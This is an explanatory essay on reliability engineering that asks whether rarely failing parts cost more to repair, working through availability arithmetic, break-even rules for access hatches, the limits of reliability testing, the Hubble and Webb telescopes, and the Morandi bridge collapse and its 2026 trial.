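# Robustness and fragility in engineered systems: why parts that rarely fail can be hard to repair

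## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Reliability engineering studies how things fail, how often they fail, and what it takes to get them working again. Engineers can reduce the number of failures or limit the harm each one causes. *Everything is broken, and it's okay*, an essay on software failure in Increment, illustrates these aims with antilock brakes, which prevent accidents, and seatbelts, which make them less harmful. The two aims can conflict, and the English humorist Douglas Adams joked about this in *Mostly Harmless* (1992), the fifth novel in his Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy series. He wrote that the difference between a device that might fail and one that cannot possibly fail is that when the second kind fails, "it usually turns out to be impossible to get at and repair". This wording comes from WIST, a collection of quotations; other copies have "get at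 or repair". In the novel, every mechanical or electrical device must carry the sentence as a warning, meant more for designers than for users.

The line is satire, and Adams offered no evidence for it, but others have quoted it seriously. The forecaster Nate Silver quoted it in *The Signal and the Noise*, his 2012 book on prediction. A network engineer found it there and, in the blog post *Things that cannot go wrong*, applied it to several networking products, complaining that they were complex behind the scenes and impossible to fix once broken. One reader objected that older technologies also keep failing in new ways, and another asked whether hiding complexity behind a simple interface wasn't a worthy goal. *Douglas Adams on Method* (2008) suggested that Adams's remarks could serve as an argument for formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving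 it correct, but then made only the weaker claim that the remarks are truisms about any design work.

On LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, one member was a little disturbed that people who think about advanced AI did not seem to know the line. Another member replied with the example of two Japanese cars. They seldom broke down, but when one did, a mechanic might have to remove the engine and charge $700 to replace a $10 part.

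All this quoting suggests that practitioners recognise the pattern, but it is weak evidence that the pattern is real, because people remember repairs that required removing the engine better than those that took ten minutes.

### A version that could turn out false

In testable form, the claim is that parts with lower expected failure rates cost more to repair when they fail.

"Expected" means expected by the designers, since their expectation determines whether they fit a hatch. "Cost" covers money, working hours and whatever the owner loses while the part is down. "Given that it has failed" is the most important phrase because it sets aside how often the part fails. To test the claim, an investigator would take many parts that do similar jobs, or two designs of the same part, and compare how often they fail with what each repair costs. The claim would be false if the parts that rarely fail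 cost no more to repair than the others. The comparison needs care because average repair time also rises when engineers eliminate the failures that are easy to repair and leave the hard ones.

Let λ be a part's failure rate and C the average cost of one repair. The claim is that C rises as λ falls.

People often confuse this claim with the complaint that reliable parts fail more often than anyone thinks, which is only about the failure rate, λ. *Accepted proofs* (2023), which discusses computer systems for checking mathematical proofs, describes the mistake behind that complaint. People assume that a well-implemented program is reliable, and then mistake "reliable" for "free from error". They could make the same mistake about a part that takes two minutes to replace, so the complaint doesn't depend on repair being hard. When both claims are true, the harm compounds, because the owner pays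 a large repair bill more often than planned.

Adams's joke can be true without reliable systems being worse overall. The overall comparison depends on the product λC, the expected repair cost per hour of operation. Suppose a redesign cuts the failure rate to a tenth and triples the cost of each repair. The claim is then true of this part, but the owner spends 70% less on repairs. The product rises only if C grows by a larger factor than λ shrinks. A LessWrong reader made much the same objection to the story about the cars, arguing that the comparison should use the expected cost per year, including the purchase price and the time lost to failures, rather than the cost of one repair.

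Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, think that more matters than the probability of failure multiplied by its severity. They study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, and they prefer an agent whose failures people can anticipate to one that fails rarely but unexpectedly. Their safety score multiplies the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, but they leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because they think averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. The preference for predictable failures comes from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It is a judgement about what people can plan for, and if the unexpected failures were rare enough, the agent that had them could still be the better choice.

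*Adams on Murphy* (2004) draws another conclusion from the joke, that the harder a thing is to reach or repair, the more likely it is to fail at a bad moment. This is a version of Murphy's law about timing, and the claim about repair cost does not depend on it.

### The vocabulary

Reliability is the probability that an item performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. An example is the probability that a car starts every morning from December to February in a cold town. Without the months and the cold, the number means very little. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a reliability claim needs an agreed definition of failure and documented evidence. (Does a car that starts on the third try count as a failure?)

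The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. A stairwell lamp that fails twice in every 10,000 hours of light has a failure rate of two per 10,000 hours. Hours are the usual unit, but Pan and colleagues note that miles driven or tasks attempted may suit some systems better.

Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is the average operating time from one failure to the next. For the stairwell lamp it is 5,000 hours. When the failure rate is constant, MTBF is simply 1/λ, and the reliability over a time t is

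R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF).

Under the formula, the chance of running for one whole MTBF without a failure is e^(−1), or about 37%, so MTBF is not a lifespan.

Mean time to repair, or MTTR, is the average time from a failure until service is restored, including detection and diagnosis. If a pipe leaks under a kitchen floor, tightening the joint takes five minutes, but lifting the boards takes an afternoon, and a fortnight may pass before anyone notices the stain. *Space Transportation System Availability Requirement and Its Influencing Attributes Relationships*, a 2008 conference paper by the NASA engineers Rhodes, Adams and McCleskey, splits a repair into finding the failed article, reaching it, repairing or replacing it, and checking that the system works again. Its basic measure excludes the wait for spare parts and paperwork, which is counted in a separate "operational" measure. Two organisations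 can therefore report very different repair times for the same job.

Maintainability is how quickly and cheaply people can inspect, diagnose and restore an item. A torch with a screw cap over its batteries is more maintainable than a phone with a glued-in battery. Rhodes and colleagues quantify maintainability as the probability that technicians who follow the prescribed procedure will complete a repair within a given time.

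Availability is the share of time an item is working. A lift that is out of order 1% of the time has an availability of 99%, whether it stops for about 15 minutes every day or for just over three and a half days once a year.

Robustness is the ability to keep working under a stated set of disturbances. A robust system loses little function under them, or loses it gradually. Fragility is a large loss of function from a small disturbance, often one outside that set. A phone in a thick rubber case is robust to falls, but it is also fragile to water if a few drops in the charging port stop it working. Protecting a system against one disturbance sometimes makes it fragile to another. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's robustness by running it on a set of tasks, running it again with faults or harmless changes in wording, and dividing the second success rate by the first.

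Redundancy means having spare items that can do the same job, so that one failure does not stop the system. A car's spare wheel is a familiar example. With redundancy, the part and the system have different repair times. Lampson (2020), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, points out that when part of a fault-tolerant system fails, the mean time to repair (MTTR) that counts is the time to switch to a spare. A driver with a spare wheel loses twenty minutes, however long the garage takes to fix the puncture. A part can therefore be hard to repair even though the system recovers quickly, provided that someone repairs the part before the spare fails too. Spares help less when one cause can disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a power cut can stop two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket.

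### What availability hides

Over one average cycle an item works for MTBF hours and is then down for MTTR hours. The share of time it works is therefore

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

Two hypothetical pumps run continuously. One fails on average every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair, while the other fails on average every 100,000 hours and takes 100 hours.

| | 1,000-hour pump | 100,000-hour pump |
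|---|---|---|
| Availability | 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 99.9% | 100,000 / 100,100 ≈ 99.9% |
| Average gap between failures | about six weeks | about eleven years |
| Length of each outage | 1 hour | just over 4 days |
| Downtime per 100,000 hours of operation | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Chance of a year's operation without failure | about 0.02% | about 92% |

The last row assumes a constant failure rate. The pumps have the same availability, but their owners would have quite different experiences. The owner of the 1,000-hour pump has a minor outage eight or nine times a year. The owner of the 100,000-hour pump most likely has no outage in a given year, but has a four-day outage about once every eleven years.

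Which is better depends on how harm grows with the length of an outage. If the pump circulates hot water through a house, an hour without it is barely noticeable, while four days in January may freeze the pipes. If it feeds a chemical process that must be restarted from scratch after every interruption, the operators would much rather have the rare stop. Availability can't determine which is better because it depends only on the total hours lost, not on how those hours are grouped into outages.

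For a dependable system, Lampson approximates the share of time lost as the mean time to repair divided by the mean time to failure. Halving the repair time therefore gains about as much availability as doubling the time to failure. He also says the common target of "five nines" (99.999% availability) allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A single stop of nearly nine hours in a century would also meet it.

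A specification that sets only availability therefore puts no fixed limit on repair time, because the longest permissible repair grows in proportion to MTBF. In the tables that Rhodes and colleagues compiled for 99.9% availability, an MTBF of about 1,000 hours allows a repair of one hour, and an MTBF of about 10,000 hours allows ten.

A worked example covers a 45-day (1,080-hour) campaign to prepare a space launch. The planners require 98% reliability over that period and 98% availability, and they can spare 216 hours for replacing hardware. But under the formula, these requirements permit an average repair time of about 1,091 hours, which is longer than the whole campaign. The planners could raise the availability requirement to about 99.9%, which lowers the limit to about 54 hours. They could instead keep availability at 98% and lower the required reliability to 90%. The limit would then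 be about 209 hours, but they would have to expect more failures and stock more parts.

This arithmetic shows what an availability requirement allows, but it is not evidence that rarer failures do take longer to repair. If designers meet an availability target through reliability alone, that target gives them no further reason to make the part easy to reach.

### How rarity could raise the cost of a repair

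Durability does not in itself make a bearing harder to unbolt. If the claim is true, it is mostly because of what people do, or stop doing, once they believe that a part will not fail. There are at least five possible explanations.

Designers who expect a part to outlast the machine may bury it behind other parts to save the space, weight and money that an access panel would need. They may also fit no sensor and schedule no inspection, so the part can suffer a hidden failure, which shows no sign until the part is needed. Technicians who see a fault once in a career have little chance to learn the repair, and those who once knew it may have forgotten it or retired. Recovery equipment that stands idle for years can develop faults that only a proof test, a periodic trial run of standby equipment, would reveal. When a service almost never stops, the builders of other systems may rely on it without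 arranging a substitute, so its failure stops their systems too, leaving more to restore.

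## How do designers decide whether a part must be reachable?

A designer may have good reason to make a part hard to reach. An access opening adds cost and weight and takes up space on every machine, and on most machines nobody will ever use it.

To let a technician reach a pump inside a sealed steel casing, the designer has to cut an opening, stiffen the metal around it, and add a cover, a gasket and bolts. The pipes and wires need detachable joints, which are heavier and more expensive than welds and solder. There must also be enough space around the pump for a hand and a spanner. The added parts can all fail. Gaskets leak, connectors corrode, and a technician may leave a bolt loose after an inspection. Rhodes and colleagues treat every part that can fail as an addition to the maintenance burden. Adding 100 connectors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the machine's life,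 creates about a 1% chance that at least one will fail.

Making parts accessible can also conflict with making a structure easy to build. The National Research Council's *Enabling Technologies for Unified Life-Cycle Engineering of Structural Components* (1991) points out that building a structure in layers may simplify construction, but technicians must then remove the layers to reach the parts underneath. Well-designed access panels shorten the work and reduce the dexterity it requires, so the owner needs fewer highly skilled technicians.

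How much time a hatch saves depends on which steps of the repair take longest. *Designing for Maintainability and System Availability*, a NASA tutorial by Lalli and Packard (1997), divides a repair into seven steps. A hatch mostly shortens two of them, getting in and closing up. If technicians spend nine hours of a ten-hour repair working out what is wrong, a better hatch will hardly help them.

### The break-even chance of failure

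Let p be the chance that a part fails during its life, R₀ the cost of repairing it without access, R₁ the cost with access, and A the cost of building the access. Access is worth building when

p × (R₀ − R₁) > A.

As before, repair costs include losses from downtime. The formula assumes the part fails at most once. If it may fail several times, p becomes the expected number of failures.

Suppose a repair costs $500,000 without access and $20,000 with it, and providing access costs $10,000. Access then saves $480,000 per failure, so it breaks even when the chance of failure is 10,000 / 480,000, or about 2.1%.

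| Chance of failure | Expected saving on repairs | Expected total cost, sealed | Expected total cost, with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $480 | $500 | $10,020 |
| 1% | $4,800 | $5,000 | $10,200 |
| about 2.1% | $10,000 | about $10,400 | about $10,400 |
| 10% | $48,000 | $50,000 | $12,000 |

At 1% the designer should seal the part, and at 10% the designer should build the hatch.

Even if no one makes a mistake, this rule makes the parts that rarely fail the most expensive to repair, as in Adams's joke. If a manufacturer applies it correctly to a thousand parts with these same costs, every part with less than a 2.1% chance of failure is sealed and costs $500,000 to repair, while every part above that line costs $20,000. A mechanic who has to repair a sealed part will think the designer was a fool, although the design has the lowest expected cost.

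The rule needs another term for the failures that access itself causes. Let q be the chance that the hatch causes a failure and L the cost of that failure. The condition becomes

p × (R₀ − R₁) > A + q × L.

If the hatch seal has a 2% chance of leaking and a leak costs $20,000 to repair, the extra term is only $400 and the break-even chance barely changes. But if a leak would flood the machine and cost $500,000, the extra term is $10,000, which doubles the right-hand side and raises the break-even chance to about 4.2%. For equipment that has to keep out water, dust or pressure, this term can determine whether a hatch is worth adding.

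Apple has published a calculation of this kind using carbon emissions instead of money. *Apple stresses device longevity, extends self service repair to Europe* (2024) quotes the case study of the iPhone's charging port from *Longevity, by Design* (2024), Apple's paper defending its approach to repair. The port is part of a module that also holds microphones and other components, and repairers replace the whole module. A separately replaceable port would need its own flexible circuit board, connector and fasteners, and making these for every phone would add emissions. Apple calculated that the extra emissions would be justified if at least 10% of phones needed a new port, and reported a service rate below 0.1%.

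*Apple's 24-page defense of its repair strategy also contains some policy changes* (2024), however, reports that independent repairers find charging ports and the chips controlling them "not an uncommon failure point", with one shop blaming cheap cables. Repair shops see only broken phones, so their impression is weak evidence of the failure rate among all phones. But Apple's service rate also misses some failures, because some owners with a broken port will switch to wireless charging or buy a new phone, especially if the repair is expensive. Even so, the true rate would have to be a hundred times Apple's figure to reach the break-even point. TechRadar's *Apple doesn’t think prioritizing repairability is always good for the environment* notes that some readers might find the argument self-serving. A more serious limitation is that the calculation counts only carbon, and omits the price an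 owner pays for a whole module and the inconvenience of a week without a phone.

Many designs split costs the same way, with the builder paying for the hatch now and the owner paying for the repair years later. Lalli and Packard say that maintenance and logistics often make up 40% to 60% of a system's total cost. They also describe projects that left out maintainability and built-in diagnostics to get a budget approved, which they say always raised the final cost. Even well-intentioned designers lacked the information to estimate support costs, according to the National Research Council. The military kept plenty of repair records, but mainly for accounting, and few of the lessons reached the people writing specifications.

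### Why the chance of failure is the weak input

An engineer can get a price for a hatch and time a repair on a mock-up. The chance of failure, p, is much harder to estimate, and underestimating it can cost more than overestimating it. Suppose the designer in the example seals the part because they believe p is 1%, but it is really 10%. The expected cost is $50,000, which is $38,000 more than the $12,000 expected with a hatch. If the designer adds a hatch because they believe p is 10%, but it is really 1%, the unnecessary hatch wastes only $5,200.

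Because the expected saving is proportional to p, a designer who is unsure of p can use the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose p is probably 1% but has one chance in eight of being 10%. The average is then just over 2.1%, which is high enough to make the hatch worth building, even though the designer is almost 88% sure that the part is very reliable.

Testing can reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If the failure rate is a constant λ, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without a failure. After a thousand failure-free hours, testers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three failures per thousand hours. To show that a part fails less than once in a billion hours, they need three billion failure-free hours, or about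 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

Regulators usually require civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that if one critical system failed at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they do not find the requirement unreasonable, but they are concerned that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets it.

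Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined possible ways around this problem. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

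They then used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to test whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years because rarer bugs take longer to appear.

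Running several independently written versions and letting them vote does not supply the missing evidence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but a shared misunderstanding could make them fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that testers who ran the system for a century would most likely see no joint failure and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

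The one exception in Butler and Finelli's analysis is a system that receives one input a day but that testers can run ten times a second, which would need only about 1.3 years of testing. They set such systems aside because these usually aren't real-time. Flight controls process at least ten inputs a second, so testing them faster than they run is much harder.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should give it a probability of

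t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. The odds are even that it will last as long again as it already has. After a thousand trouble-free hours, someone who wants even odds of a million more must have believed something close to that before the test began. The test itself can't carry the argument.

### What other evidence can add

The obvious objection to these calculations is that engineers usually know more about a part than how long it has run. They can calculate the loads on it, look at the service records of parts already in use, and choose a design close to one that has worked before.

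For physical parts, this reply is often a good one. If a steel bracket can carry five times its working load, that margin is a better reason for confidence than any length of time without a failure. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) recommends physics of failure, in which engineers identify how a part could break or wear out and then calculate the stress at each vulnerable spot. It calls the older practice of taking average failure rates from a military handbook and adjusting them for conditions inaccurate and highly misleading. It also treats experience with similar products as useful, provided that engineers examine the differences. For example, a washing machine's electronics are under much more strain in a commercial laundry than in a home.

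This evidence applies poorly to software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a mechanical engineer can test a part under more stress than it will meet in service and expect it to withstand less. Engineers can't add a safety margin to software as they can by thickening a bracket, because software fails on particular combinations of events that may look unremarkable. A development method's good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed n times out of n should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten straight successes still leave about an 8% chance that the next product will fall short, and this assumes that the next project resembles the previous ones.

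The advantage of field history is that customers supply the operating hours, but designers get it only after they have made the design decision. A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of Bell's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that just following a standard could cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that simplifies the arithmetic by pairing a full-featured channel with a second channel simple enough that it might contain no faults.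 An assessor can then multiply the chance that the complex channel fails by the chance that the simple one is imperfect. If these are one in 10,000 and one in 100, the result is one in a million, and nobody has to test the system on a million demands to get it. The assessor still needs good reasons to believe the one-in-100 figure.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument after two decades. They wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that this left doubt about the simulator and the program that judges whether each answer is right. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. I think that qualification matters, but it doesn't undermine their main point that requirements had become stricter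 faster than the means of checking them had improved. A proposed British reactor design called for a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

Most decisions about access need far less precision than this, because the designer only has to know whether p is above or below the break-even point. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 2.1%, testers must run about 144 parts through a full working life, real or simulated, without a failure, and to show that it is below 10%, they need about 30. A phone maker can easily test that many parts, but the builder of a single telescope or dam cannot, and neither could the builders of long-lived structures such as the Morandi bridge in Genoa or the Crystal River 3 nuclear plant in Florida.

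The value of p is hardest to check when getting it wrong would cost the most. If a failure without access would cost $1 billion more than one with access, and the access still costs $10,000, the break-even chance falls to one in 100,000. Testers would then need about 300,000 failure-free lifetimes to justify sealing the part. *Design for Validation* proposes that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot determine accurately. That principle favours the hatch whenever the case for sealing depends on a very small p that nobody can demonstrate.

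### Hubble and Webb

A machine's location can determine whether its parts must be reachable. For example, NASA built the Hubble Space Telescope for visits by astronauts and the James Webb Space Telescope to work without such visits.

The Hubble Space Telescope had cost about $1.5 billion by the time the Space Shuttle launched it in 1990. It orbits a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, within the Shuttle's reach, and its designers gave it handrails, doors and instruments that astronauts could slide out and replace. Soon after launch, astronomers found that its main mirror was too flat at the edge by about two thousandths of a millimetre. Astronauts installed corrective optics in 1993. Crews returned in 1997, 1999, 2002 and 2009 to replace gyroscopes, batteries and other equipment and to fit better instruments. The 1999 crew arrived after a fourth gyroscope had failed and the telescope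 had stopped observing.

A designer estimating p for each component would probably not have considered that the manufacturer might carefully polish a mirror to the wrong shape. Access was valuable partly because it allowed repairs of failures that nobody had listed.

Servicing Hubble was expensive. Estimates for one Shuttle flight run from about $450 million to about $1.5 billion, depending on whether they include a share of the whole programme's cost. At the higher figure, the five visits cost several times as much as the telescope, and on cost alone a series of replacement telescopes would have been a serious alternative. The case for servicing is stronger at the lower figure, which is closer to the cost of adding one flight when NASA was already paying to maintain the fleet. The visits also kept Hubble's instruments up to date, a benefit that is left out if only repairs are counted.

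Webb cost about $10 billion and launched in December 2021. It observes infrared light, so it has to stay extremely cold, and it orbits a point about 1.5 million kilometres away, roughly four times as far as the Moon. No existing spacecraft could take a repair crew there. Handrails would have added weight without making a repair any cheaper, so, in the rule, R₀ − R₁ was close to zero, and even a high chance of failure would not have justified them.

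For Webb, NASA spent its effort on lowering p. The telescope had to unfold in space, and engineers counted 344 single points of failure, items whose failure alone could cripple the mission. Years of ground testing helped delay the launch, and some of the tests found real faults. In 2018, for example, screws and washers came loose from the sunshield cover during an acoustic test. The designers also let controllers on Earth make some corrections. Motors behind the main mirror's 18 segments can adjust their positions and curvature, so a misshapen or misaligned mirror would not necessarily have needed a repair visit.

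The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded successfully. Based on one success in one attempt, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a second such telescope only a two-in-three chance of doing the same, if the observer has no other information. The engineers had far more information, but most of it came from analysis and ground tests. Designing Hubble for repair by astronauts and Webb to operate without repair were both defensible choices given the transport available at the time. Hubble's handrails would have added weight without any benefit if the Shuttle had never flown.

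### Replaceable units

Designers can seal components inside a unit that is easy to remove, as a compromise between making every component reachable and sealing the whole machine. The components inside can be soldered and tightly packed, while technicians only need to reach the latches and connectors at the unit's edge.

Lalli and Packard describe how NASA chooses these units. A good candidate is largely self-contained, like a power supply, with few power and data cables to the rest of the system. Astronauts in orbit, or mechanics beside an aircraft, swap the whole unit and leave any internal repair to a workshop or the factory. The replacement should need no calibration or alignment and should be physically impossible to insert the wrong way round. Units that do different jobs should not fit into each other's places.

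Replaceable units add cost and work. Each unit needs its own casing, fasteners and connectors, and the owner has to buy spares, store them and move them to where they are needed. Built-in tests must identify the failed unit correctly, or technicians will replace one that works. A workshop then has to repair and recertify the failed unit, or the owner has to throw it away. The National Research Council's 1991 study listed the unnecessary consumption of large assemblies among the reasons military support costs rose above plan.

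These costs raise R₁. In the earlier example, a repair with access cost $20,000. If technicians must replace a whole assembly for $170,000, access saves only $330,000 per failure, and the break-even chance rises from about 2.1% to 3%. Smaller units would make each replacement cheaper, but they would need more connectors, which can also fail. The iPhone's charging port raises the same problem because Apple built it into a replaceable module.

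A spectrograph on the Hubble Space Telescope stopped working in 2004 after its power supply failed. The designers had intended astronauts to replace the whole instrument, and had provided no easy way to reach the circuit boards inside. To change one board in 2009, the astronaut Mike Massimino had to remove more than 100 small screws while wearing pressurised gloves. Before he could start on them, he had to break off a handrail by hand because one of its bolts was stuck.

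## What happens when a part meant to last must be inspected or replaced?

Hubble's designers had planned for astronauts to remove the spectrograph, but nobody had made such a plan for the stay cables of the Morandi bridge in Genoa or the steam generators of the Crystal River 3 nuclear plant in Florida. The cables corroded out of sight, and the bridge fell. At Crystal River, workers replaced the generators but damaged the building so badly while reaching them that the plant never ran again.

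Both structures used prestressed concrete. Concrete is strong when squeezed but weak when pulled, so builders run lengths of steel called tendons through it, stretch them and anchor the ends. The tendons then squeeze the concrete, and a load has to overcome that squeeze before it can open a crack. In post-tensioning, builders stretch the tendons after the concrete has hardened, usually inside ducts left in it.

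### How the Morandi bridge protected its steel

The Italian engineer Riccardo Morandi designed the bridge, which opened in 1967 and carried a motorway over the Polcevera river, railway lines and houses. Calvi, Moratti and colleagues (2018) reconstructed its history from public documents in *Once upon a Time in Italy*. The longest spans hung from three towers on piers 9, 10 and 11. Each tower held up about 170 metres of deck with only four sloping stays, whereas a modern cable-stayed bridge usually has many. Morandi also encased the steel of each stay in concrete, which almost nobody copied.

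According to Invernizzi, Montagnoli and Carpinteri in *Very High Cycle Corrosion Fatigue Study of the Collapsed Polcevera Bridge, Italy*, the concrete casing was supposed to protect the steel from corrosion and make the stays much stiffer. In a stiff stay, the concrete shares the weight of each passing lorry, so the stress in the steel varies less, which reduces metal fatigue.

The builders first hung 352 steel strands over the top of the tower to carry the weight of the deck. Each strand was a half-inch-thick rope of seven wires. The builders then cast the concrete casing around the strands in separate segments, because the strands changed shape as the weight on them grew and would have cracked a continuous casing. After filling the gaps between segments, they ran another 112 strands through ducts, for a total of 464 per stay, and stretched the added strands to squeeze the concrete. Finally,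 they pumped cement mortar into the ducts to seal the steel and bond it to the concrete.

Morandi expected the concrete to stay compressed under every load, so that it would never crack and let in water. Calvi and colleagues checked this with a simple calculation. The 112 strands had a total cross-section of 10,404 mm². At an assumed stress of 900 megapascals (MPa), they pulled with a force of about 9,400 kilonewtons (kN). Spread over the casing's 1.07 million mm² of concrete, that force produced a compressive stress of 8.7 MPa.

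| Stage | Change in the casing | Stress in the casing |
|---|---|---|
| Builders stretch the 112 strands | | 8.7 MPa of compression |
| They add the neighbouring spans and the road surface | 7.5 MPa less compression | 1.2 MPa of compression |
| The heaviest traffic in the 1960s rules crosses | 2.8 MPa less compression | 1.6 MPa of tension |

The concrete could therefore have gone into tension and cracked under the heaviest traffic. This estimate is rough because it assumes a perfect bond between steel and concrete and ignores the concrete's slow shrinkage. Even if the concrete cracked, the steel alone could have carried about 2.8 times the maximum load while it was sound.

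### Why nobody could see the corrosion

The mortar was a bigger problem. The strands in Morandi's ducts left hardly any room for it. Modern ducts leave about 50% more empty space, and modern mortar flows far more easily. Calvi and colleagues conclude that Morandi's ducts were "essentially impossible" to fill. This is consistent with photographs published by a commission of the Italian infrastructure ministry, which show no mortar, and with later inspections, which repeatedly found none.

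An empty duct exposes the steel to damp sea air and removes one of the warnings an inspector outside might see. When mortar grips a strand along its whole length, a break releases the tension only nearby, so the concrete there loses compression and may crack visibly. A strand in an empty duct goes slack from end to end when it breaks. The whole casing then loses a little compression and the stay stretches slightly, but there may be no visible crack.

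Measuring the stay's stiffness might not have helped either. Invernizzi and colleagues calculated that a corroding stay could keep almost all its original stiffness until it broke. Their model treats the finished stay as one solid piece of prestressed concrete, which is hard to reconcile with empty ducts. Calvi and colleagues doubt that the steel and concrete had bonded, and they expect a stay that is losing steel to become longer and more flexible. They think that measuring how the bridge vibrated could probably have shown whether there was a bond, but nobody seems to have pursued this in the 1990s. Although they disagree about how much warning instruments could have given, both groups agree that someone looking at the concrete could have missed serious damage to the steel.

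A hidden weakness in a stay was especially dangerous because the bridge had no backup if the stay failed. Calvi and colleagues simulated the loss of the stays on one side of a tower. The force in each remaining stay rose from about 22,600 kN to 39,000 kN. Undamaged cables could bear that force, but the deck was twisted by loads far greater than it could withstand. On a bridge with many stays, engineers can slacken and replace one while its neighbours carry the load, but at Genoa they first had to build another way to hold up the deck.

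### What engineers found in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, maintenance crews discovered that the stays of all three towers had deteriorated, in some places much more than in others. At pier 11, engineers installed steel cables outside the old stays and transferred the entire load to the new cables. They kept the old stays only because this made the transfer easier. At pier 10, most of the damage was near the top of the tower, so they strengthened the stays there.

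They judged the stays of pier 9 to be less corroded and scheduled no work on them. They planned instead to monitor the steel by reflectometry, in which an instrument sends high-frequency pulses into one end of a cable and records the echoes from defects. They used general rules about how fast corrosion progresses to estimate that pier 9 would reach its "limit condition" around 2030. Calvi and colleagues found this conclusion "somewhat intriguing", partly because it is unclear what the limit condition was.

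The forecast put the limit more than 30 years away, and the pier lasted about 25. An error of that size is not surprising, because nobody could see the steel properly. But the forecast was a poor reason to leave the stays alone, because no one could tell whether the pier would reach its limit in 2030 or 2015, and being wrong by a few years meant a motorway would collapse onto a city.

The signs worsened after 2010. Inspectors found strands that had lost their tension and moved freely, and in 2015 they estimated that most of the reinforcement they examined was 10% to 30% corroded. In one of the beams between the towers, they could move every wire in two exposed cables by hand. Vibration tests in 2017 gave inconsistent results for different stays, which the testers attributed to differences in corrosion and lost tension. The operator had a project to strengthen the bridge but never carried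 it out.

### The collapse and the trial

Pier 9 collapsed during a rainstorm on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. In video the police later released, the south-east stay breaks first, near the top of the tower.

Court-appointed experts found that 68% of the stay's inner strands and 85% of the outer ones had lost between half and all of their cross-section, Blitz Quotidiano reported. If those proportions held where the stay broke, the 464 strands together had lost at least 36% of their steel and perhaps as much as 86%. A stay built with a safety factor of 2.8 reaches its limit under full load when it has lost about 64%, so corrosion on this scale could have made it fail without any unusual load. But the motorway's operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, argued that the experts' work suggested the stay was not the cause of the collapse.

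In their second report, the experts blamed corrosion at the top of the stay. Business24's *Inadeguatezza della manutenzione* (2020) quotes their opinion that proper inspections would very probably have prevented the collapse, and their finding that nobody had done maintenance work on that stay since 1993. The experts also said that the operator had neglected Morandi's advice.

On 16 July 2026 a court in Genoa convicted 32 of the 57 defendants. It acquitted the others or found that the time limit for prosecuting them had passed. In a short summary, described in an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, the court identified a "system of defects" in one stay and called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable". It said staff at Autostrade and its engineering subsidiary, Spea, failed to carry out required monitoring, and some ministry officials failed to supervise them. Autostrade's former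 chief executive, Giovanni Castellucci, received the longest sentence, 12 years in prison. The court found all 32 guilty of negligently causing the collapse, according to the text of the ruling in Telenord's *Ponte Morandi, Castellucci condannato a 12 anni*.

The defence argued that an original defect in the stay caused the disaster and, according to The Straits Times' *Former Italian motorway boss sentenced to 12 years’ jail over Genoa bridge*, that no maintenance programme could have prevented it. Libero Quotidiano's *Ponte Morandi, la sentenza* describes the defect as a void inside the stay that encouraged corrosion, and notes that the court's own experts had also identified it. Consultants for Spea testified that the corrosion there was far worse than anywhere else on the bridge, and that people had noticed the construction errors behind it when the bridge was built but had kept quiet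 (Espansione TV, 2024). According to Telenord's *Ponte Morandi, avvocati divisi sulla sentenza*, Castellucci's lawyers also said that he had never refused money for maintenance and had promoted the strengthening work approved in 2017.

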